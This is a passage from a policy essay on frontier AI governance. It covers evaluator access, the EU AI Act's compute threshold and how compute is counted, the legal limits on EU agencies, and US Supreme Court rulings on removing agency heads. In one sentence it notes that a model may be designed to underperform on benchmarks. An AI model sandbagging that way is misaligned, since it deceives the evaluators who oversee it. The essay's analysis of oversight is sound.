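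Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedded evaluators will make it seem normal for companies to set the terms of their own examination. This worry is justified, but it is a better reason to add public rules than to give up access that no outside tester has had. More fundamentally, the arrangements cover only companies that want them, so the developer that most needs an examination may refuse it.

### What evaluators still need from a public authority

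Institutes and private evaluators can do the scientific work, but a body with legal authority has to make sure that the work happens and has consequences. Most obviously, evaluators need a right of access that does not depend on a company's goodwill. That body could enforce this right without testing models itself, by ordering a developer to admit an institute or a licensed evaluator and fining the developer if it refused.

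A public authority is also the obvious body to receive unredacted reports. If a developer removed a passage from the published version, officials could compare the two and restore anything the company had no good reason to hide. These checks would cost little and make the published reports much more believable.

An evaluator can report that a model helped with nine of the twelve steps in planning an attack, but somebody must also decide whether society should accept that risk, which is a political and legal question. Companies already have their own answers. Anthropic, for example, has suggested a draft bill to Congress under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic may be right that governments should intervene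 rarely, but developers should not have the last word on when a government may stop their products.

An authority that left the testing to others would need far fewer specialists than AISI has, but it would still need some. Officials who could not tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one would have to trust the evaluator's summary, and they would struggle to notice if a licensed firm began assessing its customers too leniently.

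## Who should set the thresholds

Experts, governments and technology companies have all called on the Commission to revise the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for different reasons.

### How the line works

Ideally a regulator would apply the strictest duties to the most dangerous models, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Training computation is a substitute measure that developers can estimate in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by external experts for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. Models that use more computation also cost more to train, so a computation threshold tends to pick out the companies with the most money. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million.

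The usual estimate for a language model is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Users might hardly notice the difference between the two models, but the law would presume only the second to have the "high impact capabilities" that bring extra duties.

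The formula is rough but works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of the top speed they reached. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

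Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer that got 9 × 10^24 from the formula might therefore get 1.26 × 10^25 from its hardware records. The researchers propose requiring developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, which here is about 1.06 × 10^25. Under this rule the smaller model would be above the threshold, although the formula alone would place it below.

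### Why the number needs upkeep

The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate it increases tenfold in about a year and a half, so a fixed computation threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers ordinary ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold in the coming months.

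Growth in computation is a reason to raise the threshold, but better training methods are a reason to lower it, because developers can get the same abilities from less computation. If society adapts, that is another reason to raise it. For example, a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix most of them.

On balance, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They thought the current threshold would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

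### What the number misses

A developer can greatly improve a model after its initial training without much more computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on this later stage and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. The later stage counts as training under the Act. If the developer of the smaller model above used the same share, its total would rise from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. But Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total. Under that rule, a developer that kept its later training at 19% of the total might stay below the threshold.

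A bigger gap is that training thresholds leave out the computation used when a model runs. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it often does better with more time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the EU's threshold may therefore miss the real source of new abilities unless regulators stretch the meaning of "training" quite far. Erben and colleagues reply that the companies using a model often decide how long it works on a problem, so a threshold for developers should not cover that decision. This is fair to developers, but a small model run with a lot of computation could still do serious harm.

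Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates a similar problem. The smaller model might need only 5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own because it builds on the training of a much larger model. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the developer would count the larger model's computation if it produced signals tailored to the smaller model during training, but not if it produced a set of answers that anyone could reuse. They exclude the latter on practical grounds, because the larger model may have written 100 answers for each one the developer kept, and its owner may not disclose how much computation it used.

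Rules about which computation to count can matter more than the threshold. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much computation to choose each move as to learn from it. A regulator that counted only the computation used for learning would record about 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games depended on what the system had learned so far.

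### From presumption to designation

The AI Act allows for corrections when its threshold wrongly includes or excludes a model. A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk must base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

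The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include a model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A distilled model that was cheap to train could be designated for its abilities or its popularity.

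Changing the threshold requires a delegated act. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it also decides when that is necessary. Parliament and the Council can block the amendment but cannot rewrite it.

| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the Commission | Within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it |
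| Rebuttal | The developer argues and the Commission decides | Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline |
| Designation | The Commission, alone or after an alert from the Scientific Panel | No deadline, but the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months |
| New threshold | The Commission adopts a delegated act | Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three |

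The deadlines may require a developer to notify the Commission, and argue that its model is safe, before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows shortly before the main training run that a model will cross the threshold, and the run takes two to six months. They suggest that the developer could point to similar existing models, and they want developers to send more information after training.

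A new threshold also starts to become outdated before it applies. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will roughly double during a six-month objection period. The Commission would therefore have to base the threshold partly on a forecast of the models available by then. Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait if both confirm early that they will not object.

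The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from August 2024. Under the terms that the European Parliament and Council restated in the Digital Omnibus, the power renews automatically unless either of them objects, and either can revoke it at any time. Revoking it would not by itself give anyone else a quick way to change the threshold.

### A figure that has not moved

France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

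Euronews (2025) reported that when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the lobby group CCIA complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The final regulation left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year that included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. This order is questionable, because those criteria matter most for models that the threshold misses. If the Commission raises the threshold before settling the criteria, more models will depend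 on a process that developers cannot easily predict.

By April the Commission had not committed to a new figure. The official text, which incorporates the Omnibus, still has 10^25, and the Commission appears not to have published a draft delegated act to change it by late 2026.

The delay comes from the Commission, which has given Parliament and the Council nothing to block. It may have good reasons to wait, since companies plan training runs months ahead and a threshold that moved often would make planning harder. But the Commission has given no public timetable, so a developer planning a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP cannot tell whether the strictest duties will still apply when training finishes. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds to help developers plan.

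### How American lawmakers have handled it

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. It places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). A small laboratory that has spent most of its money on one large model is exempt from these further duties, even though low revenue does not make its model less dangerous.

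California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update these definitions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The department cannot change them itself, so the legislature would have to pass a new law, which can take longer than the EU's objection period. Unlike the Commission, however, the department has a fixed date for giving its advice.

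New York's RAISE Act also sets its computing threshold in the statute. Updating such a figure takes a new law unless lawmakers delegate the power to change it.

The federal government briefly tried a third approach. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace with a better definition. Caputo notes that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Having a minister set the threshold allows quick updates, but if the threshold depends on an executive order, a new president can quickly revoke it.

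### A measurement or a choice?

People who want experts to set the threshold tend to see the threshold as a measurement. Erben and colleagues considered an automatic formula and scheduled reviews, but tentatively preferred continuous assessment by a dedicated regulatory body. Its permanent staff would learn how computation relates to ability and could respond quickly to a breakthrough. They could also catch developers that understate their computation by looking for models that perform suspiciously well for the amount declared.

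Yet the same experts say that questions about which models to cover, and when to update the threshold, are "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective". Two regulators could agree on every measurement and still move the threshold in opposite directions because they have different goals. Suppose a new training method lets developers match a dangerous model with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator that wants to cover every model that capable should lower the threshold, even though this would also catch many harmless older models that used computation less efficiently. A regulator that mainly wants early warning of what the most advanced models can do should keep raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

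The regulator's capacity raises the same difficulty. It makes sense to set a threshold that covers only as many models as the regulator can evaluate, but politicians determine that number when they set its budget. If they funded 15 thorough evaluations a year, experts might recommend a threshold that 15 models would cross. With twice the money, the experts might recommend a lower one. A government that wanted lighter rules could therefore cut the budget and leave the experts to recommend a higher threshold.

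Setting a threshold mainly means choosing how much risk to leave unexamined in order to spare developers the cost. That is a good reason for elected politicians to make the final decision, since voters can remove them.

Politicians have their own interests, though, as the French and German campaign shows. A tenfold increase may well be right for the reasons Erben and colleagues give, but it would also please governments that want to protect their own companies. The public would find it harder to judge a later change that set the threshold just above a European developer's largest model. The Commission could describe either change as keeping up with technology.

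Experts can also be influenced, because they depend on developers for much of their information, and Erben and colleagues warn that companies may disclose or withhold it strategically. An automatic formula would not solve this. Suppose the threshold were always one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. If a developer then announced a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and that developer's models trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer face the strictest duties.

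Some parts of the job are much closer to measurement. Experts should decide how to count computation, estimate how many models would exceed each possible threshold, and judge whether a particular distilled model matches the most advanced ones. A minister has no special insight into whether two ways of counting operations are equivalent. The answers still affect who has to comply, as the Go example shows, so the experts should publish their methods.

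### Experts propose, politicians adopt

This division of work suggests a compromise in which an expert body proposes a threshold and politicians adopt or reject it. California has already done roughly this. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on governing the most advanced models. Their report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to first state clearly what they wanted to achieve. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), passed that September, states in its findings that the group recommended "sound principles".

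Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a way to replace the measure itself, not only update the number. That may become necessary if computation stops tracking ability. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but a developer can only run them after training, and a model may score badly because a question is poorly worded or because someone designed the model to underperform. The Commission can already add benchmarks by delegated act, but Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to replace computation with something quite different, such as a developer's revenue.

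The EU's experience shows how the middle course can fail. Experts working for the Commission's research centre recommended 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The Commission, which had no duty to reply, neither adopted the figure nor publicly committed to another. California's department must give advice every year, but lawmakers can ignore it too.

Requiring the Commission to respond to the expert body's recommendations would help. The body could publish a recommendation every six months, along with the number of models and companies each possible threshold would cover. The Commission would then have three months to adopt a delegated act or publish its reasons for refusing. Including the objection period, a change would take six to nine months. That is slow for AI, but the Commission could designate an especially worrying model in the meantime.

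The expert body would need the right to publish without the Commission's permission, and members whom the Commission could not dismiss for an unwelcome recommendation. It would not need legal personality or the power to fine anyone, so either a standalone agency or a well-protected panel could do this work. It would matter less whether EU law lets an agency adopt the threshold itself, because the agency would only propose it.

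### Why Zenner and Koomen leave classification to the Commission

Zenner and Koomen give "institutional and political reasons" for not handing this task to their agency. They also argue that separating classification from enforcement would protect technical enforcement from policy decisions about how far the rules reach.

The separation also prevents the agency from moving the threshold to suit itself, an advantage they do not mention. Their agency would charge fees to the companies it supervised, so if it also set the threshold, it could lower the threshold to increase its income or raise it to reduce its workload.

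But the agency would need some say in where the threshold is set. Zenner and Koomen plan for about ten staff per supervised company. If the Commission left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and ten more companies than they expect crossed it, the agency would need about 100 more people at that ratio. It should at least be able to publish its view of how many companies it can supervise properly.

Their reason is persuasive for the general threshold, which applies to every developer and involves a choice about costs and risks, but much less persuasive for decisions about individual models. Suppose an American company argues that its new model poses no systemic risk while its government is threatening tariffs. If the Commission accepts a weak argument to protect a trade deal, the agency cannot enforce the systemic-risk duties against that model. Zenner and Koomen want to remove political pressure from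 investigations, but the pressure would move to an earlier stage, where outsiders would find a favourable decision harder to notice.

The Commission could keep control of the general threshold while the agency decided rebuttals and designations under published criteria. If lawmakers thought that gave the agency too much power, they could instead have the Commission decide each case after the agency published a technical opinion, with trade secrets removed. A commissioner could still overrule the agency's experts, but would have to explain publicly why a model the experts considered among the most advanced should be exempt from the strictest duties.

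## What the law allows an agency to decide

If EU lawmakers wanted an agency to decide which models face the strictest duties, they would have to respect limits that the EU's top court first set in 1958. In the United States, by contrast, Congress can give an agency wide powers, but since June 2026 it has generally been unable to stop the president from dismissing the people who use them.

### Scrap metal, pensions and short selling

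In the 1950s, European steelmakers needed more scrap than they could buy locally, and imported scrap cost more. The High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, made steelmakers pay into a fund that subsidised imports, and it let two private-law bodies run the scheme. When the High Authority ordered Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, to pay a sum these bodies had calculated, Meroni challenged the order in court and won.

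The judges gave two main reasons in *Meroni*. The first was that an institution cannot delegate more power than it has, and the High Authority had to explain its decisions and defend them in court while the private bodies did not. The second, which has mattered more since, was about discretion. An institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy, because this "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in Patrin, 2021).

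The test is therefore whether a body applies criteria that lawmakers have set or makes policy choices of its own. An agency that fines developers for reporting a model more than two weeks late is applying a rule. If the law told it only to keep AI "acceptably safe", it would have to decide how much risk Europeans should accept.

The European Court of Justice's *Romano v INAMI* (1981) added a second limit. Mr Romano received invalidity pensions from both Belgium and Italy, and the Belgian insurance institute wanted to recover money it thought it had overpaid him. The amount depended on an exchange rate chosen by a committee of national officials. The Court held that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt acts "having the force of law". The committee's decisions could help national institutions but not bind them.

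Many lawyers concluded that EU agencies could have no discretion, as *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) explains. That view became hard to maintain after the financial crisis, when Article 28 of a 2012 regulation gave the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, emergency powers to restrict or ban short selling across the Union. A short seller typically borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul Article 28.

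The Court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, sided with the UK on another point, but the judges did not. He thought that the power went beyond harmonising national laws, so the EU needed a different legal basis, which requires every government to agree (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013). If the judges had accepted this, a single government might have been able to block an AI agency with similar powers.

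The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Article 28 in January 2014, finding that various conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion (*Judgment in Case C-270/12*, 2014). ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or the stability of the financial system, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to weigh the effect on market efficiency, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, and could choose between only two kinds of measure. According to the Court's press release, reprinted by Wired-Gov, ESMA also had to consult the EU's systemic risk board, notify national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could also define the relevant threats in more detail.

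The judges dealt with *Romano* by pointing to the treaties, which now let companies challenge EU agencies' acts in court, including acts that apply generally. That right would make little sense if agencies could never adopt binding acts. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Advocate General's warning that agencies could become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". The Court answered that judges can control an agency if the law defines its powers precisely enough.

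The ESMA judgment relaxed the 1958 test but did not abolish it. Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014) points out that the Court had to stress how narrow ESMA's power was to uphold it. The UK's barristers came from those chambers and had lost the case, so they had reason to look for limits in the judgment, but the Court's long list of conditions supports their reading. An AI agency could have some discretion if lawmakers specified when it may act, what it must consider and which measures it may choose.

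### Why only the Commission can amend the Act

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU sets a separate limit. A law may delegate the power to amend or supplement its non-essential parts only to the Commission. The Commission uses this power to change the AI Act's computation threshold, so an agency could not take over that job without a change to the treaty.

In the short-selling case, the UK also argued that Articles 290 and 291 left no room for agencies to adopt any general rules. The Court disagreed because ESMA's emergency power was part of a wider set of rules for a field that needed specialist expertise. But ESMA did not rewrite the regulation when it banned short selling, whereas an agency that replaced 10^25 with 10^26 in the text of the AI Act would be using a power that the treaty reserves for the Commission.

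Financial agencies still write much of the detail in rules that the Commission formally makes, and the Commission needs a good reason to overrule them. ESMA drafts a "regulatory technical standard", consults the public and sends the draft to the Commission, which has three months to decide whether to adopt it. If the Commission wants changes, it must return the draft with reasons, and ESMA has six weeks to revise it. The Commission can then adopt its own version or reject the standard, but it cannot change the content without first consulting ESMA.

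The founding laws of the financial agencies bar these standards from involving "strategic decisions or policy choices". Under the same limit, an AI agency could draft the rules for counting computation, such as whether the total for a small model must include the computation of the larger model used to train it. But the threshold itself is mainly a political choice, so it does not belong in a technical standard.

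Lawmakers could still require the Commission to adopt an expert body's recommended figure or explain its refusal. That would comply with Article 290, because the Commission would keep the decision.

### The limits applied to AI

No court has ruled on an AI agency, so the verdicts in the table are predictions. They assume that lawmakers give the agency the Commission's current powers, in similar wording.

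| Task | Could an agency do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a threshold | Barred | Article 290 lets only the Commission amend the Act; an agency could draft or recommend |
| Designating a model | Doubtful | The Act lists criteria but does not say how to weigh them |
| Ordering an evaluation | Safe | The order concerns one model, has a defined purpose and can go to court |
| Fining a developer | Safe for clear breaches, doubtful for others | Missing a deadline is a fact, but whether safeguards are adequate is a judgement |
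| Publishing a risk assessment | Safe | It binds nobody |

Most of the doubt comes from vague wording, which lawmakers could tighten. Two careful officials could apply the Act's designation criteria to the same model and disagree. Lawmakers could require the agency to designate any model that matched the five most capable models on a published set of tests. The agency would have less freedom to respond to new dangers, but its decisions would be much easier to defend in court. An agency that only advised the Commission on designations would avoid the problem altogether.

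Bruegel also treats the choice of which companies and models to regulate as the Commission's most discretionary power. Zenner and Koomen gave political reasons for leaving that choice with the Commission, and the case law also provides a legal reason.

Fines raise a similar problem. The AI Act sets a ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover and requires the Commission to consider factors such as the severity and duration of the breach. For a large company, the Commission could therefore choose a fine anywhere between almost nothing and several billion euros. The law under which ESMA fines credit rating agencies is much more specific. It lists the possible breaches, sets a range of fines for each and specifies how to adjust the amount. As a hypothetical example, an AI law might set a fine of €10 million for refusing access to a model and increase it by half if the refusal lasted more than six months.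 An eight-month refusal would then cost €15 million. Lawmakers could instead use percentages of turnover so that the fines mattered to the largest developers.

Some breaches do not fit such a schedule. Bruegel thinks that the AI Act carries a fairly low risk under *Meroni* because it is mainly a product law, and checking whether a product meets set requirements involves little discretion. This is convincing for duties such as keeping a model's documentation up to date, but less so for the duty to reduce systemic risk, where Bruegel itself accepts that judging a developer's measures can be subjective. If a model still helps with 3% of dangerous requests after its developer has added safeguards, somebody has to decide whether that is low enough. The Commission could decide this in advance by setting detailed standards, and the agency could then check whether developers met them.

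The power to withdraw a model from the market is the hardest to transfer. The Act lets the Commission request a withdrawal when "necessary and appropriate", which might mean weighing a danger against the losses of thousands of businesses. A short emergency suspension would be closer to ESMA's ban, especially if the law defined the emergency and made the agency review the suspension every few weeks. The Commission could decide on any permanent withdrawal.

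The EU already divides decisions in this way when a large bank fails. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up a plan for the bank, and the Commission must endorse the plan's discretionary parts. In June 2024 the Court relied on *Meroni* to hold, in a case about the Spanish bank Banco Popular, that the plan became binding only through that endorsement. The same arrangement would be lawful for withdrawing an AI model, but it would bring back the political influence that a standalone agency is supposed to remove.

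### Two readings of AMLA

Supporters of an agency often point to AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. It will choose the riskiest financial groups under criteria set in law, supervise them directly, issue binding decisions and impose fines. According to Bruegel, AMLA's creation in 2024 confirms that a significant transfer of power is now considered compatible with EU law. The Commission proposed AMLA, and Parliament and the Council approved it, even though lawyers at these institutions know *Meroni* well.

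A more cautious reading is that AMLA shows what lawmakers think the treaties allow, but only the Court can settle the question. AMLA has not yet started direct supervision, so no bank has had an AMLA supervisory decision to challenge. AMLA also came into being eight days after the Banco Popular judgment, which showed that the Court still takes *Meroni* seriously.

A legal challenge could also come late. A member state normally has about two months after a law's publication to challenge it directly, as the UK did over short selling. But a company can argue that the law is invalid when appealing against a decision made under it, which may be years later. If an AI agency opened in 2030 and imposed its first large fine in 2033, the developer could then ask the judges to rule that the agency should never have had the power to impose it. If they agreed, they would annul the fine, and the agency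 might be unable to impose others until lawmakers had amended its founding law.

AMLA is good evidence that Parliament and the Council would accept an AI agency with power to investigate and fine. It is weaker evidence that the Court would uphold all of that agency's powers, because AMLA enforces fairly detailed rules, such as those on checking customers' identities. Experts still disagree about how to measure systemic risk in AI, so an agency would be on safer legal ground in its early years if it fined developers mainly for withholding information, refusing access or breaking specific standards.

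### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

EU law allows an agency's head to have a protected term but requires limits on the agency's discretion. American law long allowed both broad discretion and a protected head. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. Congress used similar protections for dozens of other agencies.

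In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

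Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf so that voters know whom to blame. He said an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, and he identified three such powers at the FTC: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court.

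Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the ruling upset a practice going back to 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She also noted that the Constitution never mentions dismissal. The majority replied that independent agencies were still subject to politics after leaving the president's control, because Congress gained influence over them.

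A federal AI agency that set binding thresholds, ordered companies to submit models for testing or fined them would clearly use executive power. Making the agency a separate legal entity would not protect its head from dismissal, because the Supreme Court looks at what a body does rather than its legal form. The board that oversees the auditors of public companies is a nonprofit corporation that can own property and sue in its own name, but in 2010 the Court struck down its members' double protection from dismissal.

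A fixed term would not help either. Without protection from dismissal, a term is only "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor", as Roberts wrote in a second case the same day. If Congress gave the head of an AI agency a seven-year term, the president could still end the appointment at any time.

The agency's testers may also be exposed to dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "extraordinarily broad" and contained no explicit exception for the civil service rules that protect many federal employees. The Court did not rule on the status of those employees. But a tester who expected to be fired over an unwelcome result would have reason to soften it, even if the firing later proved unlawful.

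The ruling makes it riskier to create a powerful federal AI agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned that presidents would now control the wide powers Congress had given to independent agencies, and could combine them against a business they disliked. If an AI agency could hold back models, a president could use that power against a developer that had criticised him, or tell the agency to leave a friendly developer alone.

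### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The second case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. President Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud. Five of the US Supreme Court's nine justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond. They also held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without good cause.

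The majority relied on history. The first Congress created a national bank that was independent of the president, a later one created a second, and the Fed "follows in this lineage". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*, and the justices may look for similar founding-era precedents before allowing others. AI regulation has no obvious precedent of that kind, so a good argument that it needs independence as much as setting interest rates does would probably not be enough to win an exception.

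Congress could not easily solve the problem by putting AI regulation inside the Fed. In a footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Supervising the AI that banks use might be close enough to the Fed's existing work, but deciding whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons would not be.

### Routes that remain in the United States

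A body that only studies and reports has the best chance of keeping a head whom the president cannot remove at will. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature". In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn also suggests that agencies in the legislative branch may fall outside the rule. Congress could therefore set up an office to assess large-scale AI risks, publish its findings and advise on thresholds.

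Compulsory testing would put this protection at risk. Under the opinion, investigative powers are executive when an agency uses them to enforce the law, but investigating to help Congress legislate is acceptable. An office that could fine a developer for refusing access would look more like an enforcer. Asking a congressional committee to subpoena the information would be safer. But the committee might refuse or take months, and the office would then depend on politicians in Congress instead of the president.

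Congress could also charter a private institute. The opinion mentions the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as bodies that Congress has chartered without giving them executive power. The National Academy of Sciences, chartered in 1863 to advise the government, would be a closer precedent for AI. Such an institute could choose its own head and test models with developers' consent, but it would have no more power to require access than Britain's AI Security Institute has.

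American courts expect a public authority to keep the final say when a private body helps to regulate companies. A private self-regulator, run by the industry under public supervision, would therefore struggle to combine independence with real power. If it could ban a model by itself, a developer could challenge the ban as an unlawful transfer of public power. If a federal agency had to approve the ban, the president could dismiss the agency's head and appoint someone who would refuse. Licensed private evaluators would face a milder version of this problem. They could write honest reports, but under one of the bills in Congress, the Department of Commerce would control their licences.

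Congress can still write procedures that make political interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes, before a commission can act. Suppose an AI commission had five members and needed four to make a decision. A president who dismissed two would stop it from acting until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The rule would keep him from quickly using the commission against a company, but it would help a president who wanted no enforcement.

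Another option is a clause that cancels the agency's powers if a court strikes down its head's protection from dismissal. In earlier cases the Court removed only the protection and left the agency's powers in place, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that *Slaughter* did not decide whether the same should happen at the FTC. Such a clause would keep the president from controlling those powers, but it would also let a president who opposed AI regulation try to end it by dismissing one person and waiting for the lawsuit.

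A duty to publish would be more useful against leniency. Congress could require the agency to release the main results of every evaluation within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The president could still dismiss the agency's head over an unwelcome result, but the agency could not legally hide the result, and the public could ask why the president had objected to it.

State agencies are the clearest way around the ruling. In *Slaughter*, the Court interpreted the part of the Constitution that concerns the president, and the majority says nothing about state regulators. It notes that most early states made their governors share power with a council. How far a legislature can protect a regulator from the governor depends on the state's constitution, so the protection allowed may differ between California and Illinois. States can also divide appointments in ways that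 Congress cannot. The governor of California appoints only two of the five board members of the state's privacy agency, and the attorney general and the two chambers of the legislature choose the others.

California, where many leading developers are based, could give an AI agency a similar board. But the agency would not automatically have access to federal intelligence about threats, and a developer might argue that one state was trying to regulate the whole country. A president with enough support in Congress could also remove the agency's powers without dismissing anyone, because Congress can override state law.

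## Does independence improve enforcement

Supporters of a standalone agency think that political pressure distorts the Commission's decisions and that an independent body would resist it better. There is some evidence on both points, but it comes from platform law, competition law and banking, because the Commission has had powers over AI models only since August 2026.

### Where bias comes from

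An enforcer may go easy on a company because it cares more about another goal. The Commission wants good trade deals, the votes of national governments and a successful European AI industry, and any of these could affect how it treats a developer.

Trade pressure is the easiest to see because American officials apply it openly. In August 2025, President Trump threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, according to Bruegel. In November, the United States demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirming in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act.

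Bargaining with member states is harder to observe, because a favour to a national champion would leave little evidence. Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission hesitates to take governments to court for fear of upsetting the Council. Member states don't always want leniency, though. In November 2025 President Macron of France criticised the Commission for its reluctance to tackle large American companies.

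Pressure like Macron's could make the Commission too harsh on foreign firms. Bruegel found that the words "protect European" appeared in the Commission's documents on digital policy and related areas an average of four times a year between 2000 and 2019, and 48 times a year between 2020 and 2025. This increase doesn't show that any particular fine was unfair. ITIF, an American think tank, considers the Digital Markets Act itself discriminatory. An agency could not settle that complaint, because even an impartial one would fine mostly American firms under a law that covers mostly American firms.

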